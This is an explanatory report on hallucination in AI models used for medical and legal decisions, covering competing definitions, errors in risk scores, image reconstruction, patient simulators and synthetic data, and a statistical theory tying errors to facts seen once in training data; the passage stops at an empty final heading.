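# Hallucination in AI Models Used for High-Stakes Decisions, and the Role of Data Quality

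## What counts as a hallucination, and when is a decision high-stakes?

A hallucination is an error in an AI model's output that is plausible enough for its intended user to take as correct. The best-known examples come from chatbots. In 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a legal brief, which ended up citing court cases that did not exist. Doctors, banks and courts now use AI models too, and their plausible errors can affect someone before anybody notices them. People often blame hallucinations on the data that models learn from. How far this is right depends on how a model gets from data to output and on what counts as a hallucination.

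### How models learn

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, developers feed in an example, compare the output with the answer they wanted, adjust the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, and repeat this across the dataset. The trained model then applies whatever patterns it learned to new cases. It has no other information about the world unless someone gives it a document, a scan or a search tool.

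A predictive model outputs a score, a class or a forecast. A hospital might train one on past admissions, each labelled by whether the patient developed sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and use it to score each new patient's risk. A generative model produces new text, images or records that resemble its training data. The large language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors are generative, and they learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of "The dog barks at the", where likely continuations include "cat" and "postman" and a randomising step picks between them. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because that sentence is far more common in the training text than the version with "Berlin". This reliance on frequency works well for capitals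 but is less reliable for facts that few people have written down.

The first, general round of training yields a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example clinical notes.

Some models attach a confidence to their output. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a calibrated weather forecast, where it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets four in ten wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignores the confidence will still be misled four times in ten. Instead of giving a doubtful answer, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person.

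### Unfaithful, false or plausible

The use of "hallucination" for language models began in machine translation, where researchers applied it to translations unrelated to the source text (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). Research on automatic summaries adopted the idea. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort what a document contains, from extrinsic ones, which add material that a reader could not infer from it. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries in that study had one or the other, and over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. The few true additions still count as hallucinations under this definition, which is awkward because, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out, a true addition can improve a summary.

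Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, the definition of "hallucination" no longer referred to a source, and the word came to mean fluent output that is false about the world. There are therefore two standards. Faithfulness is agreement with the source given to the model, and factuality is agreement with the world. An output can meet either standard and fail the other. For example, if a patient's record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that repeats the allergy is faithful but false, while one that reports no such allergy is true but unfaithful.

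In a neater example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might well call this a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues would therefore require evaluators to state their assumptions: which reference they judge against (a document, a database, the real world), how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then splits the output into single claims, labels each one true, false or unknown, and counts the output as a hallucination if any claim is false. Stating the assumptions does not settle which reference is the right one, but without them a report that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means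 little.

A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, so it also depends on whether an output is a sentence, an answer or a whole record. If 20 out of 100 ten-sentence answers contain one false sentence each, the rate is 20% of answers or 2% of sentences.

Faithfulness and factuality don't account for how an error looks to the reader. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so that "I don't know" never counts as one. They audited 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

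The most useful definition for decisions comes from staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Their paper, *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), defines a hallucination as a plausible error, which is impactful if it worsens the task the output is used for and benign if it does not. An obvious error that a user can trace to a known fault of the device does not count as a hallucination, however much damage it does.

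Granstedt and colleagues treat plausibility as a continuum, with a threshold that depends on the task and on whether the user is a specialist, a layperson or another algorithm. In the 2023 paper *Black Box Warning*, researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was detailed and tidy, but it recommended starting HIV drugs at once, which a randomised trial had shown to increase deaths in such patients compared with waiting. It also recommended treating the pressure in the skull medically, although guidelines call for draining fluid. A nonspecialist could easily have found the plan sound, while a specialist in the disease would have seen that it was wrong.

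The other half of the definition also depends on circumstances. A wrong diagnosis in a summary may be harmless while nobody acts on it, then affect a patient's treatment a year later when another doctor reads the summary before prescribing.

A hypothetical comparison shows why the plausibility of errors matters as well as their number. Tool A makes 10 errors per 1,000 cases, most of them glaring, and its users catch 9, leaving 1 uncaught. Tool B makes only 4 errors per 1,000 cases, but they look right, and its users catch 1, leaving 3 uncaught. If each uncaught error does equal harm and a caught one does almost none, tool B does about three times the damage despite making 60% fewer errors. Its users would have to catch three of its four errors to match tool A. A buyer who compared only accuracy figures would choose tool B. Granstedt and colleagues explain that clinicians' intuition and existing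 checks developed around conventional devices, whose errors tend to be visible, so both can miss a plausible error.

Granstedt and colleagues leave the measurement of the threshold to others, so two evaluators may classify the same error differently. Their definition is also a proposal by FDA scientists, not agency policy. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, observe that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does not use the word "hallucination". For their own field, they prefer a narrower definition that counts only plausible fabrications and classes a real lesion erased by the software as an "illusion". That distinction does not help a patient whose tumour is missing from the scan. The FDA staff's definition covers any plausible error and does not require the output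 to be text, so it can extend to images, synthetic records and perhaps bare scores.

### The quarrel over the word

Psychiatrists were among the first to object to the term "hallucination", because in psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and language models don't perceive anything. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, propose "confabulation", the term for false details that a patient produces without recognising them as false, often to fill a gap in memory, though they concede that fewer people understand it. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, worry that "hallucination" could stigmatise people who do hallucinate, and suggest "AI misinformation".

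"Confabulation" emphasizes missing knowledge, so it covers only some errors. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) accept the term for chatbots, except when a model repeats a mistake from its training data. They call such a model "simply misinformed". For speech-recognition software that inserts words nobody spoke, they think "hallucination" fits rather well. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, which also excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because of bad training data. For example, given identical instructions, a model may name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one run and a wrong one on the next.

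Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, so replacing the popular word with a clinical one has not ended the confusion. They define it as a wrong answer that persists under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try, which suggests that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot access it. If any of those changes brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". By that definition, the sotorasib error is not a confabulation.

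In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) raise a more radical objection. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that chatbot output is at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only this lack of concern, whereas "hard" bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The term applies to true output as well, because the same process generates true and false sentences. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add a practical reason, which is that speaking of a program as if it had a mind may shift blame away from the people who built it and those who relied on it.

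Fisher argues that language models can bullshit but need not. In October 2023, she prompted ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it responded with a story that included photographers. In November, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. One prompt on two dates is thin evidence, but it suggests that indifference to truth is a property of particular systems and that developers can reduce it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index of that indifference, which researchers can use to compare a model before and after a round of training.

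These terms imply different theories about why models make false statements. If the cause is a gap in memory, the obvious fix is to supply the missing data. If models produce text through a process that never checks for truth, better data will make false statements rarer but won't change that process. "Hallucination" is an imperfect term, but it is the one most people know, and as the FDA staff use it, it doesn't assume either theory.

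### When the stakes are high

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can cause severe or irreversible harm. Hallucination is even more dangerous when the user has little time to check the output or is unable to check it.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2014) already grades medical software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the weight that the software's information has in the decision. In the FDA's reproduction of the grid, software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition is level IV, the highest. Software that only informs care is level II if the condition is critical and level I if it is not serious. The weight matters because a doctor who also considers other evidence has more chances to notice that an output is wrong.

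US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, FDA says that software for time-critical decisions generally fails this condition. Clinicians lack the time for a review, as the training provider CITI Program explains, and people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially in urgent settings (automation bias). The guidance does not define "time critical", according to the law firm Covington's commentary, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026). It also covers only tools for health professionals, not tools for patients, who are usually the least able to verify an answer.

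Even an expert user may be unable to verify a model's output. Granstedt and colleagues note that when a model inserts a false diagnosis into the summary of a patient's record, the diagnosis is likely to look plausible to any doctor who doesn't know that patient's history well. The lawyer of 2023, by contrast, could have looked up the cases. How often clinicians catch such errors has to be measured, because their job titles are a poor guide to it.

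### Five defects in data

"Poor data quality" covers faults that produce different errors and need different repairs. Granstedt and colleagues mention misleading documentation, wrongly filled-in values and outdated material. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists inadequate representation, outdated data and "source-reference divergence", a mismatch between an input and its reference answer. Grouping these faults by what has gone wrong and adding a fault of timing gives five defects.

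1. Missing cases. The dataset holds few or no examples of a situation that the model will meet, such as a rare disease or an obscure point of law. Coverage is the general term for how well training data represent the cases in use.
2. Wrong content. Something in the data was false from the start, for instance a scan with the wrong diagnosis attached. When wrong answers stand recorded as correct ones, the term is label noise. Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, because the patient dropped out of follow-up or the doctors disagreed.
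3. Content the input does not support. A radiologist's report may compare today's scan with last year's. If the training data pair that report with today's scan alone, the model learns to write comparisons with scans it never received. The report is true and the scan is genuine; the fault lies in pairing them.
4. Outdated content. A guideline or statute was correct when someone wrote it down, and medicine or the law has since moved on.
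5. Wrongly timed records. The information is true, but it carries the wrong time or became available only after the moment at which the model has to act. Suppose a hospital trains its sepsis model on records that already include the antibiotics doctors ordered once they suspected sepsis. The model can then score well on past patients by picking up the doctors' suspicion. At the bedside, in the hours when a warning would help, no such order exists yet.

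## Can a model that predicts, rather than writes, hallucinate?

A sepsis model outputs a number, such as a 4% risk. If the patient develops sepsis that night, some researchers would call the output a misprediction, while others would call it a hallucination. The choice of word affects which errors a hospital counts and whether anyone checks how convincing those errors look.

### Two uses of the word

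In its narrower sense, "hallucination" applies only to generated content. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, uses the term this way when describing the risks of deep learning in healthcare. It lists fabricated court cases and errors in AI-written clinical notes under hallucination, but lists a sepsis model that misjudges risk under bias in training data. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, also discuss predictive and generative models separately. Their concerns about predictive models are calibration, decision thresholds and whether performance holds up at other hospitals. With generative models, they worry about fluent text that omits an important diagnosis or sounds too certain.

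One advantage of the narrower use of "hallucination" is that statisticians already have good measures for mispredictions. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model doesn't flag. Calling a missed case a hallucination doesn't improve either measure. A probability is also harder to refute than a sentence. If a model gives a patient a 4% risk of sepsis and the patient develops it, the estimate may still have been right, whereas checking a single fabricated court case is enough to show that it is false.

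FDA staff use "hallucination" more widely, to cover any plausible error. This is useful because it makes evaluators ask whether the user could have noticed the error. A doctor can check a suspicious sentence against the patient's chart, but a risk estimate of 4% looks the same whether or not it is sound. If a chatbot writes "sepsis is unlikely", a risk model displays 4%, and both mislead the same doctor, the narrower use calls only the chatbot's error a hallucination, though the harm is the same. Baydili and colleagues note that clinical systems increasingly combine prediction and generation, so the narrower use may cover only part of a product.

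The wider use also has a drawback. Almost every wrong score looks plausible, so for a score given alone, "hallucination" means nearly the same thing as "error". Granstedt and colleagues also discuss only imaging, synthetic images and language models, so applying their definition to a risk score extends it beyond their examples.

That step requires a way to tell when a score is an error, and there are at least two. One is to compare the scores of a group of patients with their outcomes. If 30 of 100 patients with a score of 4% develop sepsis, the scores are wrong for that group. Another is to check the decision based on the score. If a hospital has set its alarm to sound at 20% and it stays silent for a patient with sepsis, the alarm has failed. Under either test, a predictive model can hallucinate in the FDA staff's sense. Anyone who only needs to count the errors can still use the narrower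 vocabulary.

### Risk scores and classifiers

Many risk models end with the logistic function, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weighted sum of the patient's data. It returns a probability between 0 and 1 for every value of *z*, and no value of *z* indicates that the patient is unlike anyone in the training data.

Suppose a hospital trains a simple sepsis model on adults, and the model learns *z* = 0.06 × heart rate − 8. An adult with a heart rate of 80 gets a risk of 4%, and one with a heart rate of 120 gets 31%. A healthy newborn with a normal heart rate of 150 gets 73%. Few doctors would believe that figure, but an underestimate is harder to spot. Beta-blockers slow the heart, so a patient with sepsis who takes them may have a heart rate of 80, and the model will put the risk at only 4%.

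A classifier that chooses between diagnoses has a similar problem, because its probabilities usually have to add up to 100%. If its only options are pneumonia, heart failure and healthy lungs, it has to divide the 100% among them even when the patient has a fourth condition. The probabilities don't include a check for unfamiliar cases, but developers can add one that makes the model abstain.

Patients with short records are a common kind of unfamiliar case. *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that learn from sequences of medical events, reports that performance often degrades when a model has data from only one visit. Researchers frequently exclude such patients from training and testing by requiring a minimum record length. The published accuracy then does not cover people who are visiting the hospital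 for the first time.

A model can also make errors on patients who are well represented in its data if it learns a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for the wrong reason. AHRQ gives the hypothetical example of a sepsis model trained at a hospital where most sepsis cases were in intensive care. The model may learn to rely on the patient's unit instead of blood pressure or white blood cell count, and then underestimate the risk to patients on general wards who have clear symptoms.

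A model that relies on such a shortcut can do well on standard tests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, 80 of them among the 200 patients in intensive care and 20 among the 800 on the wards. A model that uses only the patient's unit predicts a 40% risk for everyone in intensive care and a 2.5% risk for everyone on the wards. These predictions are perfectly calibrated because they match the rate of sepsis in each group.

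The shortcut also does well on AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The unit-only model ranks 62,400 of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs correctly and ties on 25,200, so its AUROC is (62,400 + 12,600) / 90,000, or 0.83. Yet it uses no vital signs, and it gives the 20 ward patients with sepsis the same 2.5% risk as the 780 without it. More records from the same hospital would repeat the pattern, but a test on ward patients alone would expose the problem by giving an AUROC of 0.5.

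AHRQ's sepsis model is a hypothetical example, but AHRQ also cites evaluations of real models. In one, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, changed its diagnoses and treatment recommendations based solely on a patient's race or sex.

In *EHR2Path*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) tested how well REMed, a 2024 model that selects the relevant events from a long patient record, predicted whether intensive-care patients would die within 24 hours. REMed raised no false alarms, but it identified only 41% of the patients who died (95% confidence interval 25% to 57%), a failure that would be difficult to notice from its output. Pellegrini and colleagues then fine-tuned their own model for the same task. It identified 72% of the deaths, still missing more than a quarter, and raised false alarms for 6% of the survivors.

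Most intensive-care patients survive any given day, so a forecast of survival rarely looks odd. In the narrower vocabulary, deaths the model fails to predict are false negatives. Under the wider definition, it also matters whether bedside staff would have noticed the errors, which a test on stored records can't show.

### Image reconstruction

In image processing, "hallucination" used to be a positive term. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers first used it for software that turned low-resolution pictures of faces into high-resolution ones. Face-recognition systems needed sharp images and often had only blurry ones. The software was therefore meant to add plausible detail, but doing the same to a medical scan is hazardous.

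A CT or MRI scanner records measurements, and software then calculates an image consistent with them. Hospitals want to take fewer measurements because this reduces the radiation dose in CT and the time a patient spends in the scanner. But with too few measurements, many different images fit the data equally well.

In the simplest example, a scanner measures only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, which is 10. The true values could be 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or any other pair that adds up to 10. To choose between them, the software needs a prior, which is an assumption about what images usually look like. Conventional methods use a formula written by engineers, such as one that favours smooth images, while newer methods learn the prior from earlier scans. If neighbouring pixels nearly always match in those scans, the software will output 5 and 5. If a patient's true values are 9 and 1 because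 of a tiny bright lesion, the lesion will then be missing from the image. With a different prior, the software could instead insert a lesion into healthy tissue, and either wrong image would match the measurement perfectly.

Further processing can't fix this, because no calculation on a set of measurements can increase the information they contain about the patient, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Any extra detail has to come from the prior, and therefore from images of other people. Granstedt and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction can still help a radiologist see what the scanner measured. They also point out that even a large training dataset may lack rare abnormalities, which are often what the radiologist is looking for.

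In their clearest example, Granstedt and colleagues reduced the resolution of a complete abdominal CT scan by a factor of four and had an AI model restore it. The restored image looked convincing but contained two loops of bowel that the patient did not have, along with some features resembling plaque. These errors were evident only when the image was compared with the original. They also show a conventional reconstruction from a scan that covered only a limited range of angles, which has obvious erroneous lines running across it. They class both the lines and the false bowel loops as impactful errors, but only the loops as a hallucination.

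A hospital that uses such software to avoid taking a complete scan will have no complete scan to compare the result with. A radiologist who suspects that older software has blurred a lesion can turn its smoothing off, but a learned prior may have no off switch and may leave no visible trace. Granstedt and colleagues cite a 2024 clinical report in which AI reconstruction of a fast MRI scan falsely showed joint cartilage separated from the bone (delamination).

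Engineers have some partial remedies. One method keeps fixed the part of the image that the measurements determine and lets the network fill in only the rest. In the two-pixel example, this would keep the sum at 10 but could still produce the wrong split. Another method adds noise during training, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input but also reduces its performance. Researchers can measure that sensitivity by searching for the tiny change in the input that alters the image most, but this doesn't show whether a radiologist would believe the altered image.

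The problem gets worse when software converts one kind of scan into another. PET mainly shows metabolic activity and CT shows anatomy, so the same PET scan could match more than one CT image. Granstedt and colleagues advise against using generative models for such conversions. Missing cases in the training data have a similar effect, because a model trained without any patients who have a certain disease has no basis for converting a scan of someone who has it. Granstedt and colleagues cite a model that converted one type of MRI image into another and added tumours that were absent from the input.

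People on both sides of the argument over the word "hallucination" would probably apply it to the bowel loops. Yet the software was estimating something that really exists, so its image is as much a prediction as a risk score is. This is a good reason not to distinguish too sharply between models that predict and models that generate.

### Simulated patient futures

Some newer models predict a patient's future by generating it one event at a time. They use the patient's record so far to produce the next event (such as a blood test, a drug, or a transfer to intensive care), add that event to the record, and repeat. Researchers call the resulting simulated future a trajectory. Doctors might one day use trajectories to anticipate problems or compare treatments.

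The method's weakness is that the model predicts each step from its own earlier output, including any errors. If it wrongly generates a kidney injury on day two, its predictions from day three onwards are based on that injury. Zhu and colleagues write that errors can cascade exponentially in this way. They illustrate the problem with impossible events that might result, such as a negative blood pressure, a discharge before the admission, or a pregnancy test for a man, but these are not counted cases. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step, and one mistake spoils everything after it, the chance of 24 correct steps in a row is only 0.95^24, or about 29%.

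Measured declines are much smaller, because a small mistake does not usually make the later predictions wrong. *EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests on 579 hospital stays. In the first, a model predicted each step from the patient's true history; in the second, it continued from its own earlier predictions. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, scored 0.717 in the first test and 0.618 in the second, on a combined measure of numerical and categorical results where 1 is perfect. The paper's own model, also called EHRWorld and trained on about 110,000 hospital stays, fell from 0.839 to 0.765.

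The kind of training data mattered more than the size of the model. The smallest version of EHRWorld, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.755 on whole trajectories, while a general-purpose model with 235 billion scored 0.506. Models specialised in medical text did no better (0.401 to 0.506), so training on medical text apparently does not enable a model to predict how a hospital stay unfolds. The comparison favours EHRWorld somewhat, since its training data came from the same database as the test. The simulations also started with diagnoses taken from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so all the scores are probably higher than a hospital could expect on the day of admission.

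Impossible events seem to be rare in practice. Pellegrini and colleagues checked the simulated records from EHR2Path and found no blood-pressure readings that contradicted each other, whereas 0.17% of the real intensive-care readings did. Only 0.28% of the simulated intensive-care vital signs fell outside the normal range of the database, compared with 1.69% of the real ones. However, a simulation with fewer extreme values than reality may be leaving out the emergencies that doctors want to anticipate.

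Developers can also forbid impossible events. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026), fixed rules let the simulator start a form of organ support only if the patient is not already receiving it, and stop it only if the patient is. These rules don't ensure that the simulator is right about whether a patient needs a ventilator on a given day.

A model that predicts a pregnancy test for a man is hardly hallucinating by the FDA staff's definition, because any doctor would see the mistake, though another algorithm might not. Wrong predictions of possible events are more dangerous. In 500 simulations of whether a patient would leave intensive care within three days, EHR2Path was right 69% of the time. It predicted discharge too early in 21.8% of the simulations, and missed a discharge or predicted it too late in 9.2%. A discharge predicted too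 early looks like any other predicted discharge, and it could lead a hospital to promise the bed to someone else.

The best counter-evidence comes from *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026), which reports that the predicted probabilities of clinical events closely matched how often those events occurred, across a range of tasks and time horizons. A simulator can be well calibrated on average even if most of its individual trajectories are wrong. If 30 out of 100 simulations of a patient include a transfer to intensive care, the sensible reading is a 30% risk. A doctor who sees only one of those 30 gets a detailed story with dates and lab values, and may take it as a forecast. How misleading a simulator is therefore depends partly on whether its designers show one trajectory or a summary of many.

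It is also not obvious what a simulated record should be judged against. The review *Medical world models* (2026) points out that the recorded future is "not purely biological", because a record also reflects which tests doctors chose to order. Pellegrini and colleagues accordingly describe EHR2Path as predicting what the hospital will write down next. If a simulated night contains no blood-sugar reading, the model is predicting that nobody will measure blood sugar that night. A user who concludes that the patient's blood sugar will be stable has misread the output, even if the simulation matches the eventual record exactly.

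### Synthetic patient tables

Hospitals can rarely share patient records freely, so researchers generate tables of artificial patients with similar statistics. Because a row isn't meant to describe any particular person, it is hard to say what would make it false. Pilgram and colleagues chose a strict definition. They sorted numerical values into ranges, then counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if it had no exact match in the real population. They measured how common such records are and whether they harm predictive models trained on them.

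The researchers began with 12 real health datasets, ranging from about 31,000 intensive-care records to 4 million hospital discharges. By including different sets of variables, they made 6,354 training datasets of 10,000 records each. They trained seven kinds of generator, from decision trees to neural networks, on each training dataset and used each trained generator to produce ten synthetic datasets. The hallucination rate, counted per record, ranged from 0.3% to 100%, with a median of 99.1%. For all seven kinds of generator, it rose with the complexity of the data, meaning the number of variables and the number of values each could take.

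The median of 99.1% mostly reflects the definition, which counts any record absent from the population as a hallucination. A table with 30 yes-or-no variables allows 2^30 possible records, or just over a billion, and a population of one million people can contain at most 0.1% of them. A generator that produces a realistic new patient will therefore nearly always produce one who is absent from the population. The hospital's next real patient would probably count as a hallucination too. The definition also catches absurd records, such as a woman with prostate cancer, but it doesn't distinguish them from plausible records that happen to be missing from the dataset, such as a man with breast cancer. A generator could score 0% by copying real patients, but that would defeat the purpose of protecting their privacy.

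To find out whether the hallucinations did harm, Pilgram and colleagues trained two kinds of predictive model on the synthetic records, one using decision trees and the other a small neural network. They tested the models on 10,000 real patients whose records were not in the generators' training data. For most generators, the hallucination rate had no significant effect on AUROC. The largest significant effect was a fall of 0.0002 for each percentage-point increase in hallucination rate, so even a rise from 0% to 100% would lower AUROC by only about 0.02.

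Pilgram and colleagues suggest that many of the mismatches involve variables that have little to do with the outcome. If a generator gives a patient an unusual postcode, for example, the record may match nobody, but a model that predicts readmission from age and diagnosis will learn much the same from it. Other mismatches involve very rare values, which have little influence on predictions for most patients.

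The estimate is based on only 8,766 of the 44,478 generators that Pilgram and colleagues trained (19.71%), because in most of the datasets nearly all of the rates were too close together for meaningful analysis. The result also doesn't mean that synthetic data are as good as real data. On the California hospital discharges, the median AUROC of the tree-based models fell from 0.810 with real training data to 0.666 with synthetic data, while that of the neural networks fell only from 0.854 to 0.824. On a Canadian COVID-19 dataset, both kinds of model lost about 0.19. The synthetic data clearly made these models worse, but counting the records that matched no real patient did not show why.

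Unrealistic records may matter more in other uses of synthetic patients. Pilgram and colleagues mention clinical trials in which synthetic patients replace a control group. Researchers would match each treated patient to similar synthetic ones, so an unrealistic record could directly affect the estimate of the treatment's effect.

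## Why do models invent answers where training data are sparse?

Of the five data defects, missing cases have the most developed theory. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai's paper with Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reports this test and proves that a base model will produce errors of this kind even if every statement in its training data is true.

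### From classifying statements to generating them

The proof compares generating true statements with telling true statements from false ones. A model that generates only true statements must give them high probabilities and give almost no probability to false ones, so anyone who could read those probabilities could use them to tell the two apart. Therefore, if the training data give no way to tell true statements from false ones, the model can't reliably avoid generating false ones.

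To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide a set of plausible statements into |*V*| valid ones, which form the set *V*, and |*E*| errors, which form the set *E*. The base model's error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates is in *E*.

They then set up an imaginary "Is-It-Valid" test. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random from *E*. To turn the model into a classifier, they count a statement as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. The share of the test that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. The result is

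err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text above the 1/|*E*| threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

The classifier can go wrong by accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted one with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier can also go wrong by rejecting a true statement. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because it can include at most |*V*| true statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

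Suppose 100 people come up equally often, and the model has learned 80 of their birthdays. Ignoring 29 February, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so |*V*| is 100 and |*E*| is 36,400. The model gives each learned birthday a probability of 1%. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads the 1% evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/36,500, just under the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier accepts the 80 learned birthdays and rejects every date for the other 20 people, including the right ones, which makes err_iiv 10%. Exactly 80% of both the real text and the model's output lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% − 0.27%, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

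The bound is useful only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is, because of how developers train base models. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the text *x*. Suppose 80% of real text lies above the threshold but only 70% of the model's output does. Slightly raising the probability of everything above the threshold, and lowering the rest to compensate, would then reduce the loss. The slope of the loss under this adjustment equals δ. Training reduces the loss until such slopes are close to zero, so δ becomes small if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

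OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and further training made it less so. Kalai and Vempala (2023) show the same measurements in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but acknowledge that picking one of four options is a different task from composing a statement.

### Facts that appear once

Using the bound requires an estimate of err_iiv. Kalai and Vempala had already used a different method to solve the problem for arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Birthdays are an example, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess a stranger's.

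If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the true date could be drawn at random after training without changing what the model has learned. The classifier therefore does no better than chance on such facts. Its error rate on the whole test, err_iiv, is at least half the share of facts missing from the training data, weighted by how often they come up. The bound doubles err_iiv, so the model's own error rate, err, is at least about equal to the missing share.

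Nobody can directly count the facts missing from training data, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If one training example is picked at random, the chance that its fact appears in no other example is exactly sr. A new example from the same source is in nearly the same position, so the chance that its fact is missing from the training data is about sr.

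Suppose 1,000 training examples each state a birthday, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. If people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The wrong answers mostly concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The 200 people mentioned once are used only to estimate how often those unseen people come up, and the model may well have memorised the 200 birthdays.

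The full version of the result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The third term allows for chance in a limited sample, and it is large. With 1,000 examples it comes to 2.4, or 240 percentage points, so the 20% in the example is a rule of thumb with no guarantee behind it. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the term shrinks to 1.5 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate. No general bound for calibrated models could therefore be much higher.

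This minimum depends on which facts are missing from the training data, so a hospital would not lower it by correcting every mistake in its records. False content adds errors beyond this minimum. Kalai and Vempala write that their bound has nothing to do with data quality, but by quality they mean correctness, and the bound depends heavily on quality if the term includes coverage.

The singleton rate varies with the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about someone's tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts report something mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Few journal articles are singletons, because even an article that nobody cites usually appears in several indexes and on its author's web page. The theory therefore gives no reason for a model to invent references,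 yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may invent them because it lacks the capacity to store every title alongside everything else it has to learn.

### Tests of the theory

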